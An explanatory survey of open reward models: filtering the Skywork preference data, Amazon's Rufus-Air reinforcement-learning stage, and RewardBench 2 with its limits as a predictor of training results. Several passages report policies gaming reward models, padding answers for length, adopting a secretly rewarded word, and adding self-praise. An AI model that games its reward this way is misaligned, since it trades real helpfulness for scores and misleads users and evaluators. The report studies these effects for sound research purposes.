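Liu and colleagues tested individual components only in the first round of Stage 1 because repeating the whole process for each test was not feasible. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be random variation between training runs. Human filtering added 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-labeled pairs as well improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

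A separate experiment found that annotators helped most when they had the means to check their judgments. The starting reward model scored 71.0. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, those who also had the five notes raised it by 1.1, and those who used the full protocol, including search engines and language models, raised it by 3.2. Each condition used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is much too large for that.

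The team also found that about 290,000 filtered pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough for an 8B model to beat INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the previous best open model. They present this as proof that data quality matters more than volume. However, INF-ORM was trained on Skywork's earlier set of about 77,000 pairs, so the smaller model had almost four times as much data. The comparison shows that more and better data can make up for a nearly ninefold difference in model size.

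### When a reward model chooses its successor's data

A reward model used as a filter can pass its errors on to the next model. If it favors long answers, for example, it will discard many of the pairs in which people preferred a short one. The remaining pairs will contain little evidence against long answers, so a new model trained on them will agree with the old one, and its developers could mistake that agreement for confirmation that both are right. Skywork has more than once used one reward model to filter the training data for another. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) describes a reward model for text and images. The team scored the whole dataset with a preliminary reward model and used the scores to select 150,000 samples for training the final one.

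*WorldPM* (2025) tested the effect on forum data, in which users' votes determine the preferred answer. The researchers dropped every pair in which a 72B reward model scored the rejected answer higher. On data from Quora, the filter raised a new model's accuracy on the original RewardBench from 69.0 to 85.4. On data from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with stricter quality control, accuracy rose only from 84.4 to 84.9.

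They also trained models on the discarded pairs, with the original labels. The model trained on the pairs whose labels the filter contradicted most strongly had an accuracy of 15.8, far worse than guessing. Reversing all of that model's choices would give an accuracy of 84.2, about the same as that of models trained on the pairs the filter kept. *WorldPM* concludes that filtering teaches a new model the filter's own standard, and recommends treating contradictions in forum data as genuine human preferences.

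The experiment supports the conclusion but not necessarily the recommendation. Even if every forum label had been random, the discarded pairs would still be the ones that contradict the filter, and a model trained on them would learn the opposite of the filter's preferences. People therefore have to examine the pairs to distinguish mistaken labels from legitimate disagreement, since the result cannot.

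Liu and colleagues had people check samples of the pairs that different filters kept and reversed:

| Filter | People agreed with the kept label | People agreed with the reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's 2024 model built on Llama 3.1 (8B) | 69% | 57% |
| Skywork's 2024 model built on Gemma 2 (27B) | 72% | 61% |
| Both of these older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from Stage 1 | 78% | 79% |
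| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

The two older models together did no better than the 27B model alone, as expected, since they share a developer and make many of the same mistakes. *WorldPM* likewise found little benefit from filtering with two large reward models instead of one. The gold model did much better because its training labels came from people.

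The gold set limits the circularity at several points. It determines which version of the reward model is best, and it supplies the examples that guide the language models. In Stage 2, the gold model can also reject any label, even one that the best model and the language models agree on. An error that spreads through the silver labels from round to round therefore still has to pass a check by the gold model, which was not trained on those labels.

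This protection is incomplete. People disagreed with 14% of the kept labels in the sample, and at that rate about 3.6 million of the 26 million pairs would have the wrong label. The gold labels also reflect the standards of a small team, which included some of the paper's authors. If members of the same team checked the samples, they agreed with the labels partly because the gold model had learned their standards.

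The gold set is probably weakest on matters of taste. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, and language models checked many of the objective pairs before people saw them. When people relabeled gold pairs without help from language models, they matched the original label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences and that not all the discarded pairs were wrong or useless.

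Developers can use human labels for only a small share of the data if they choose that share carefully. *RLTHF*, a method published by Microsoft, uses the distribution of a reward model's scores to find pairs that a language model has probably mislabeled, and sends those pairs to human annotators. On two datasets, it matched the results of full human annotation with 6–7% of the human effort.

### Whether outsiders can check the data

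Skywork has released the V2 reward models but apparently not the SynPref-40M data. Its announcement linked to the models, a code repository and the paper, but not to the data, and in April 2026 the repository's description listed only models. Readers have asked Liu and colleagues on the paper's Hugging Face page to release the pairs and the filtering code, but had received no public reply as of May 2026. License terms don't seem to prevent a release, since the paper states that the sources permit redistribution.

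Outsiders can therefore study what the V2 models prefer, but they can't see which 14 million pairs the filter rejected or test whether those pairs had something in common. The original sources are public, so another team could repeat the procedure, though not exactly. The revised paper lists OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B among its language-model judges, but that model came out in August 2025, a month after the V2 models, so it can't have been used to judge the data behind the July release.

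Many laboratories could afford a smaller version of the process. Liu and colleagues outline one for $50,000, but the items they list would cost more than that. Their 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each and 500,000 language-model labels at $0.05 each would use the whole budget, leaving nothing for the several million Stage 2 pairs they also include at $0.01 each. Reducing the language-model labels to 200,000 would leave $15,000, enough for 1.5 million Stage 2 pairs.

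### Filters in other training sets

Other researchers now use Skywork-Reward-V2 to filter data. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) used the 8B Llama version to score five responses to each of 3,854 prompts, 19,270 in total, and rank each set of five from best to worst. In 444 of these sets, or 11.5%, at least two responses had exactly the same score. The researchers removed those sets, along with any in which neighboring responses scored too close together.

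The ties arose largely because the reward model ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by storing fewer digits. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so slightly different scores often round to the same value. The choice of software can also shift a score by 0.125. In a usage example from Liu and colleagues, the same answer to an arithmetic problem scores 23.0 with one program and 23.125 with another. A filter that relies on very small differences may therefore be sorting responses by rounding error.

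Researchers disagree about whether a large score difference indicates a good preference pair. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used Athene-RM-8B to filter preference pairs built from real users' conversations, and kept only pairs with a difference of at most 1, on the reasoning that large differences often come from ambiguous prompts. It also required the rejected response to score at least −1. This fixed cutoff assumes that scores are comparable across prompts, which Bradley–Terry training does not ensure.

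In *RM-Distiller* (2026), a language model rewrote rejected responses to improve them. Setting the minimum difference too low let in rewrites that were hardly better than the originals, while setting it too high removed the subtle contrasts from which a reward model learns fine distinctions. A minimum of 3 worked best, but a difference of 3 would not be equivalent on another model's scale. Fixed cutoffs are easier to justify for judges whose scores have written definitions. For example, *FineInstructions* (2026) filtered synthetic instructions and answers with Flow Judge, a 3.8B model that rates answers from 1 (irrelevant or off-topic) to 5 (fully to the point), and kept those rated 4 or higher.

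Two experiments from 2025 measured how filtering training data affected the model trained on it, although both used reward models that the researchers had built themselves. *ToolRM* (2025) started with 16,000 examples of language models using software tools. Training on all of them raised a model's accuracy from 54.0% to 61.0%. Training on only the half that the reward model ranked highest raised it to 62.5%, while training on a random half raised it to 58.4%. The random half served as a control, and its lower score shows that the improvement came from how the examples were selected, not from the smaller size of the dataset.

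*EditReward* (2025) compared several cutoffs for filtering 46,000 image-editing examples. A model trained on all of them scored 6.780 on a test of editing quality. Training on only the best 30,000 raised the score to 6.962, and training on only the best 20,000 (discarding 57% of the data) raised it to 7.086. The best share to keep depends on how much of the original data is poor, so developers have to find it by training on several subsets and comparing the results.

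## Training a language model against an open reward model: Amazon's Rufus-Air

A filter scores each example only once, while reinforcement learning scores new responses at every step, which gives the policy many chances to find the reward model's errors. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a large case in unusual detail. In September 2026, the team at Amazon reported turning GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, into a general assistant, using mostly public data and open-source software. The model has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token.

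Training ran in eight stages, each starting from the model produced by the one before. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 9 million examples. Six stages of reinforcement learning followed, for reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, terminal work and web search. Their rewards came mainly from programs that checked answers, ran tests or inspected the final state of a database, although language models judged the search answers and whether some instructions were followed. The eighth stage used scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Chang and colleagues call this stage RLHF, although it used no new human labels.

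### Why they used an open model, and why they used it last

The team wanted a recipe that other groups could repeat in full, which a private reward model would have prevented. They also had two problems that no program could check. The model's final answers had grown longer during earlier training without becoming more useful, and no earlier stage had examined them for harmful or incoherent content.

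Amazon used the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork's reward model, which is weaker than the main Llama-3.1-8B version. Liu and colleagues report averages of 79.3 and 85.8 for the two across seven benchmarks. Licensing may explain the choice, since the Llama-based versions carry Meta's terms. The lower scores may also have mattered little. When *Where and What to Reward?* trained a 4B policy against 3B and 4B Skywork models instead of the 8B Llama version, its score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose slightly from 79.4 to 80.3 and 81.3, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended answers, fell from 61.2 to about 54. Neither Qwen3 nor Llama shares a lineage with GLM, so either version would have had the mismatch that Malik and colleagues warn about.

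Chang and colleagues ordered the stages by how easily the policy could game each reward. They put the reward model last because they believed this would shorten the time the policy spends training against a gameable score. But that time depends on the length of the stage, not its position. With the reward model last, no later stage can build on bad habits the policy learned from it, but none can correct them either.

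Such habits can form quickly. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy against an older Skywork model and secretly added a bonus of half a standard deviation to any response containing the word "absolutely". In a policy that reasoned before answering, the share of responses with the word rose from 1% to 15% after 40 steps and 96% after 70. Amazon stopped after 29 iterations, but its batches were much larger, and it scored about three times as many responses as Bhaskar and colleagues had by step 70. The small number of iterations is therefore weak evidence that Amazon's policy had no time to exploit the scores.

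*Where and What to Reward?* tested both training orders on a small model. The model scored 83.2 on the mathematics test MATH500 when trained first on math with a verifier and then on chat with a Skywork reward model, and 80.4 when trained in the reverse order. The reverse order scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, 52.2 to 48.8, and Arena-Hard scores barely changed. Amazon's order seems sensible for a team that cares most about checkable skills, but Chang and colleagues did not test the alternatives and say only that it worked.

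### One training step

The stage used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each response against others to the same prompt. PPO, the older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the average score of the group instead. In each iteration, Amazon's policy wrote five responses to each of 768 prompts, 3,840 in all, and the reward model scored them on a separate eight-GPU machine. The training code then reduced the scores of overlong responses and computed an advantage for each response. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, give the formula as

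$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the response's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that response more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The algorithm limits how far a single update can go.

Suppose a user asks how to remove red wine from a wool sweater, and the policy writes four responses. The scores below and the size of the length penalty are made up. The penalty takes 10% off a positive score for every 100 tokens beyond 500 and, following Amazon's rule, leaves negative scores unchanged.

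| Response | Tokens | Raw score | After penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and brief | 300 | 12 | 12 | +1.4 |
| B: correct but padded | 1,100 | 15 | 6 | +0.2 |
| C: vague | 150 | 4 | 4 | −0.2 |
| D: long and wrong | 900 | −2 | −2 | −1.4 |

The scores after the penalty have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so A's advantage is (12 − 5)/5 = 1.4. Without the penalty, B would have had the highest advantage, at about +1.2, and A would have had +0.7, so training would have favored padding. One reason to exempt negative scores is that a 40% cut would raise D's score from −2 to −1.2, rewarding it for being long.

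Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting the group mean removes its effect, but the length penalty still depends on it. If all four raw scores had been 16 points lower, none would have been positive, so B would have avoided the penalty and won. Chang and colleagues use this penalty even though they warn that the scores have no shared zero across datasets.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify tiny score differences. If three responses score 17.0 and a fourth scores 17.125, a difference that rounding alone can produce, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.7, more than A got for being clearly the best. Amazon's team knew of this effect and dropped the division in the web-search stage, where a language model graded the answers inconsistently. In a paired test, the run without the division scored higher on held-out questions every time the two were compared.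 The team also calls the reward model's scores noisy, but describes the final stage only as GRPO, which normally includes the division.

Generative reward models are harder to use in this procedure because many of them compare responses instead of scoring each one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had such a model compare the responses in a group and used each response's number of wins as its reward. The trained policy scored 41.3 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 when the reward was the probability that the model assigned to its verdict.

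### Length penalties

Reward models often favor longer answers, so a model in training can raise its reward by writing more without improving. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) measured this effect in RLHF on Qwen3-8B. With ordinary GRPO, the average response on Arena-Hard doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When rewards were rescaled for length, the average was 1,178 tokens and the Arena-Hard score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the added text was evidently unnecessary.

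Developers can penalize length in several ways. *DLER* (2025) describes the usual method, which adds a length term to the original reward, and a simpler one, which gives zero to any response over a fixed limit. The simpler method works when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With Bradley–Terry scores, which can be negative, it could backfire by raising an overlong response's score to zero. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose developers trained their own generative reward model and built the length penalty into its judgments.

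Amazon's team also found that the choice of reward criteria can encourage long answers. In the instruction-following stage, they first gave the judge about ten criteria per prompt, including optional ones, and the policy wrote long, repetitive answers to satisfy as many as possible. When the team limited the criteria to what a response had to contain, the answers became shorter. The final stage used a reward model, which has no list of criteria to trim, so they had to correct for length afterward with a penalty. They report no run without the penalty, so its effect on Rufus-Air is unknown.

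### Choosing the prompts

GRPO needs prompts but no reference answers, so any preference dataset can supply them. Amazon considered three and used the Skywork model to score the responses already in each, after removing pairs with empty or otherwise broken responses:

| Dataset | Pairs left | Average chosen score | Average rejected score | Average chosen length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 |
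| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 |

The gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses is more informative than the scores themselves, and it is widest for HelpSteer3, at 6.65 points. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data from 2022, has negative scores, but this does not mean that its prompts are worse.

During training on HelpSteer3 prompts, however, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team concluded that the reward model could not reliably score these varied and complex requests. A wide gap on stored responses therefore did not predict a useful reward. One likely reason is that five answers from the same strong policy are more alike than a dataset's chosen and rejected responses, so ranking them takes finer judgment. The reward model may also have seen some of the stored pairs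 before, because Skywork built its training data from public preference datasets.

The team also found that training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. Training on prompts with complex instructions or agent tasks did not work either, because the reward model could not reliably detect whether a response had met all the requirements. Bhaskar and colleagues had the same problem. Their Llama 3.1 8B Instruct policy fell from 72.3 to 57.1 on IFEval, which tests simple, checkable instructions such as avoiding commas. They attribute the drop to the reward model, which has trouble detecting whether a response followed such instructions.

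Amazon chose the 75,815 filtered HH-RLHF prompts. The filter had removed about a third of the dataset because of faults in the stored responses, but training never used those responses, so filtering could have helped only if bad responses tend to accompany bad prompts. Chang and colleagues report no training result for the Arena prompts, so it is unclear why they preferred HH-RLHF. By iteration 29, the policy had been trained on at most about 23,000 of the chosen prompts.

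Controlled experiments confirm that prompts matter as much as the team's experience suggests. *Where and What to Reward?* kept the reward model fixed and changed only the source of 5,000 prompts. The policy scored 34.3 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on math problems, 47.8 on questions from many academic subjects and 61.2 on ordinary chat requests. Its MATH500 score stayed between 78.6 and 79.2 in all three cases. In experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues, training on real user conversations gave an average score of 35.4 on three chat benchmarks, compared with 32.2 for UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset with simpler prompts. A random sample from a broad training mixture, with many math and jailbreak prompts, gave only 25.5.

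### Results

Amazon measured the effect on Arena-Hard v2, in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, a model from March 2023. The figures are win rates in percent:

| Test | Before the final stage | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| Creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 | 60.3 | 61.5 |

GLM-4.5-Air is Z.ai's finished version of the same base model. Rufus-Air ended up 34 points ahead of it on hard prompts, but only 6 of those points came from the final stage of training, which used the reward model. The reward model made more difference to creative writing, where it closed about two-thirds of Rufus-Air's deficit to GLM-4.5-Air. Chang and colleagues note that they have not tried a reward model tuned for style.

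The other benchmarks that Chang and colleagues monitored during this stage moved by at most 1.3 points. IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 80.0 to 80.7. On the AIME mathematics competitions, the 2024 score fell from 85.0 to 83.75 and the 2025 score stayed at 90.0. Their table of results by stage also includes a larger drop, from 54.0 to 51.4, on Seal-0, a test of web search with conflicting sources. They say that this change spans several stages, but in the table only the final stage separates the two measurements. Seal-0 has only 111 questions, so the drop amounts to about three answers.

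The team wanted answers to be harmless as well as helpful and concise, but none of the benchmarks they list tests safety, so the published results cannot show whether this stage made the answers harmless.

### One run and one judge

Chang and colleagues used only Claude Sonnet 4 to judge Arena-Hard. The 14.4-point gain in creative writing is probably too large to be chance, but its size may depend heavily on the judge. *Where and What to Reward?* used two language models to judge the same policies on Arena-Hard. The policy trained on chat with a reward model led the verifier-trained ones by 13.5 to 15.2 points when Qwen2-72B-Instruct was the judge, and by about half as much, 7.6 points, when Gemini 3.8 Flash was.

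Reward models and language-model judges can also share biases that people do not have. Bhaskar and colleagues compared their policies before and after training on a Skywork reward model. Responses grew by about 170 words. In the policy that reasoned before answering, the share of responses containing self-praise ("Here is a comprehensive response") rose by 22 percentage points, and the share that ended by inviting another question rose by 23. A judge with the same biases would score these changes as improvements, and Amazon's length penalty addresses only the added length.

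Human evaluation could settle the matter, but it would have to be larger than researchers usually attempt. Bhaskar and colleagues ranked answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one, and preferred their 8B reasoning policy to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 60% of the time. With so few prompts, a 30 to 20 split could easily be chance.

Amazon also released the model from a single run, without repeating it or comparing Skywork with another reward model. The team tracked the reward on Arena-Hard prompts every five steps, then reported results on the same benchmark. If they used those scores to choose iteration 29, the final figures slightly overstate the gain. The run shows that an 8B open reward model can improve a 106B policy's open-ended answers, as judged by a language model, without large losses on the few other skills tested. It cannot show how much of the gain came from Skywork's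 particular preferences, or when further training would have led to over-optimization.

### Other models trained on open rewards

Rufus-Air is one of several recent models trained on scores from the Skywork family:

| Work | Policy | Reward model | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, 106B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | GRPO |
| *Apertus* (2025) | Apertus, 8B and 70B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | QRPO |
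| Bhaskar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Mainly GRPO |
| *Where and What to Reward?* | Mainly Qwen3 4B and 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | PPO |

Apertus is a family of open models from Switzerland. Its developers scored a fixed collection of responses in advance and trained on those scores, so the policy could not search for new responses that the reward model overrates. They used Skywork's scores only for uncontroversial prompts, because they reasoned that existing reward models reflect qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, which few people dispute on most topics.

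The choice of open reward model can greatly affect the results of training. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated their Llama 3.1 8B training with two other reward models. From a starting chat average of 11.5, the policy reached 35.4 with the older Skywork model, 39.0 with Skywork-Reward-V2 and only 14.8 with the popular ArmoRM. But with Skywork-Reward-V2, the policy's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.1 to 47.7, while with the older Skywork model it stayed at about 62. These results cast some doubt on their conclusion that a strong reward model can improve chat while preserving other abilities.

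## Comparing reward models: RewardBench 2 and the contamination problem

The surest way to choose a reward model is to train a policy against each candidate and compare the results, but this takes a lot of computation. Each PPO run by Malik and colleagues used 16 data-center processors for two days, or 768 processor-hours. Scoring an 8B reward model on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, takes about eight minutes. Developers therefore rely mostly on benchmarks, which test reward models on stored responses of known quality. However, a reward model with a high benchmark score may not be useful in training, and one whose training data included the test items may have an inflated score.

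Ai2 published the first benchmark of this kind, *RewardBench*, in March 2024. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and a reward model earns a point whenever it scores the chosen response higher. Starling-RM-34B, which topped the first ranking, scored 80.8 when Liu and colleagues tested it in 2025. By then the best open models had reached 95, which left little room to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues also found that gains above about 80 did not reliably come with higher scores on newer benchmarks.

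### How RewardBench 2 works

RewardBench 2, from June 2025, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In every domain except Ties, each prompt comes with four responses, of which only one is right, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | How Ai2 checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | Agreement between two language models |
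| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Programs |
| Math | 183 | Correct result | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Declines, wholly or partly, an unsuitable request | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a manual check of half |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question the user asked | A manual check of the method, not of each item |
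| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Manual check |

About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished queries from real chatbot users. Earlier benchmarks mostly reused prompts from tests of finished language models. A reward model's score on such prompts may correlate with the later results of a policy trained with it simply because both were tested on the same prompts. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with those in twenty widely used tests and found no overlap.

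RewardBench 2 also controls for the source of the responses. In a test on 977 prompts answered by eight language models, each group of reward models sharing a base model ranked that model's text somewhat higher than the other groups did. The benchmark therefore draws its responses from 20 models. In the instruction-following domain, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model, so they differ mainly in whether they obey the constraint.

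The Ties domain covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", to which "red" and "green" are equally good answers. Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. With *c* for correct answers and *w* for wrong ones, the condition is

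$$\min_c r(x,c) - \max_w r(x,w) \;>\; \max_c r(x,c) - \min_c r(x,c)$$

Suppose "red" scores 5.0, "green" 4.5, "violet" 4.0 and the wrong answer "brown" 3.5. All the correct answers score higher than "brown", but the narrowest gap is 0.5, which is smaller than the 1.0 spread among the correct answers, so the reward model fails the second part. It would pass if "brown" scored 2.0. A policy trained on the first set of scores would learn to answer "red" almost every time, even though "green" and "violet" are equally correct.

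The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, regardless of how many questions each domain has. One Ties question therefore counts nearly five times as much as one Focus question.

Most models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. In June 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, had the highest score at 77.2. Two open reward models followed closely, QRM-Gemma-2-27B at 76.7 and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B at 76.5. Both open models were weakest at precise instruction following, where they scored 37.2 and 41.9 respectively. This fits the trouble that Amazon's team and Bhaskar and colleagues had when they used a reward model to train policies to follow instructions.

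### Predicting best-of-16 results

Malik and colleagues tested whether these scores predict how well a reward model selects good responses. They had Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model that Ai2 had fine-tuned on demonstrations, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. For each prompt, they then took the response that each of 113 reward models rated highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average test results of their top-rated responses.

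Scores in individual domains can also be informative. The math score, for example, was a strong predictor of results in both mathematics and coding. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert advises users who need a reward model for best-of-N sampling or data filtering to choose one based on the domain that matters to them.

The correlation may be weaker with today's policies. When Malik and colleagues used stronger models to generate the responses, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The benchmark also measures correctness more than human preference. Among the open models Liu and colleagues tested, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with accuracy at predicting 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers.

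### Predicting training results

The benchmark was a much poorer guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu policy with PPO, and averaged its results on nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before training. The table shows six of the runs:

| Reward model's base | Its training pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
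| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The benchmark identified the bad reward models, including those deliberately trained on reversed labels. Above a score of about 50, it no longer predicted how well the trained policies would perform. Nine reward models shared the policy's lineage and had learned from similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all finished between 59.5 and 60.7.

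The reward model with the highest benchmark score, built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, was the best of the 17 at picking responses but nearly useless for training. Two others with the same base did little better in training, scoring 55.8 and 56.4. Changing the KL penalty did not close the gap. Among the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result works out at about 0.66, and the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result at about −0.72. The negative correlation comes from the team's choice of models, since the three with the wrong base for training had the highest benchmark scores, but it shows how badly a developer could do by picking the highest-scoring model.

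Because of these results, Malik and colleagues advise copying a good reward model's recipe. Anyone with enough compute for the reinforcement learning has enough to do this. Training an 8B reward model took them 64 processor-hours per pass through the data, a twelfth of the compute for one PPO run. The advice is hard to follow for the best open models, though, because Skywork has not released the V2 data.

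The experiment tested a narrower mismatch than "different lineages" suggests, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B SFT descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in later training. Malik and colleagues left out reward models that divide text into tokens differently from the policy, because running PPO with them is complicated. Their results therefore don't show the effect of using a Qwen or Gemma reward model to train a Llama policy.

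The plateau may not be general either. ArmoRM scores 66.5 on RewardBench 2, well above 50, yet Bhaskar and colleagues' Llama policy improved far less with it than with either Skywork model. Skywork's v0.2 model scores 71.7 and Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 84.1. The benchmark ranked the three models in the right order, but the 5.2-point gap between ArmoRM and v0.2 mattered far more for the policy's improvement than the 12.4-point gap between the two Skywork models.

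### Why accuracy is not enough

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain mathematically why a reward model can be good at choosing responses and poor at training. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores. If all the responses that a policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, training has little basis for making one more likely than another, even if the order is perfect. Razin and colleagues measure this spread as the reward variance:

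$$V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompt. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four responses. One reward model scores them 0.8, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.8, with a variance of 0.4. Another scores them 0.08, 0.04, −0.04 and −0.08, with a variance of 0.004. Both have the same accuracy. Multiplying the second model's scores by ten would remove the difference in variance, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A low variance then means that the reward model uses most of its range for responses that this policy rarely writes.

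They proved that the time needed to raise the policy's average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to *V*^(−1/3), averaged over the training prompts. The same limit applies to true quality. If the variance is 100 times smaller, the minimum time is about 4.6 times as long. They also considered a simplified policy in which every possible response has its own adjustable probability. For this policy, they proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost entirely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model works because it scores one truly good response far above all the others, even though it ranks the rest wrongly.

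To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as true quality and trained a 2.8B policy. Their reward models had learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and stored responses from other models:

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
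| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on stored responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with the gaps between scores reduced | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The version of ArmoRM with reduced gaps between scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, a trained reward model worked better than ArmoRM itself, which served as the standard of true quality. Accuracy mattered more as training continued, because policies trained on imperfect scores stopped improving sooner and could get worse.

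After one epoch, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on stored responses. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers made to combine high accuracy with low variance, so they illustrate the theory more than they measure the usual relationship. Averaging variance with accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94, higher than either alone. A benchmark such as RewardBench 2 measures only accuracy on stored responses.

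Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, which may explain the lineage effect. A reward model might give one policy's typical responses widely different scores and another's nearly equal ones. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. Malik and colleagues did not report variance in their runs, so this explanation of their results remains a hypothesis. Reward models also slightly prefer text from their own base model, which could contribute to the effect by rewarding the policy for imitating Llama's style.

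### When mixed lineages worked

Amazon's Rufus-Air improved on open-ended prompts even though its policy came from GLM and its reward model from Qwen3. Liu and colleagues had similar success with two smaller policies, which they trained against four Skywork reward models. They report these averages over four chat benchmarks:

| Policy | Before | v0.2, Llama 8B | v0.2, Gemma 27B | V2, Qwen3 4B | V2, Llama 8B |
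|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2 | 31.6 | 34.4 | 38.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.0 | 45.9 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 52.3 |

The Llama-based V2 model produced the best results for both policies, and the Qwen policy gained more from it than the Llama policy did. The Llama run had nearly the same mismatch as Malik and colleagues' experiment. Both teams fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and then used a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Liu and colleagues' policy gained 7.7 points, but Malik and colleagues' policy barely improved.

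The choice of tests probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Language models judged the chat benchmarks in the Skywork and Amazon experiments, whereas Malik and colleagues averaged results from a suite that mostly tests knowledge, reasoning, coding and other checkable skills. Rufus-Air also hardly improved on the skill tests that Chang and colleagues monitored during Amazon's final stage. A mismatched reward model may be able to improve a policy's writing without adding to its knowledge.

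Amazon's run also differed in ways that could have helped. The policy had already had extensive reinforcement learning, and the team had chosen the prompts by trial and error. GRPO normally enlarges small gaps between scores, which should reduce the problem of low variance. However, Razin and colleagues say their conclusions hold for GRPO too.

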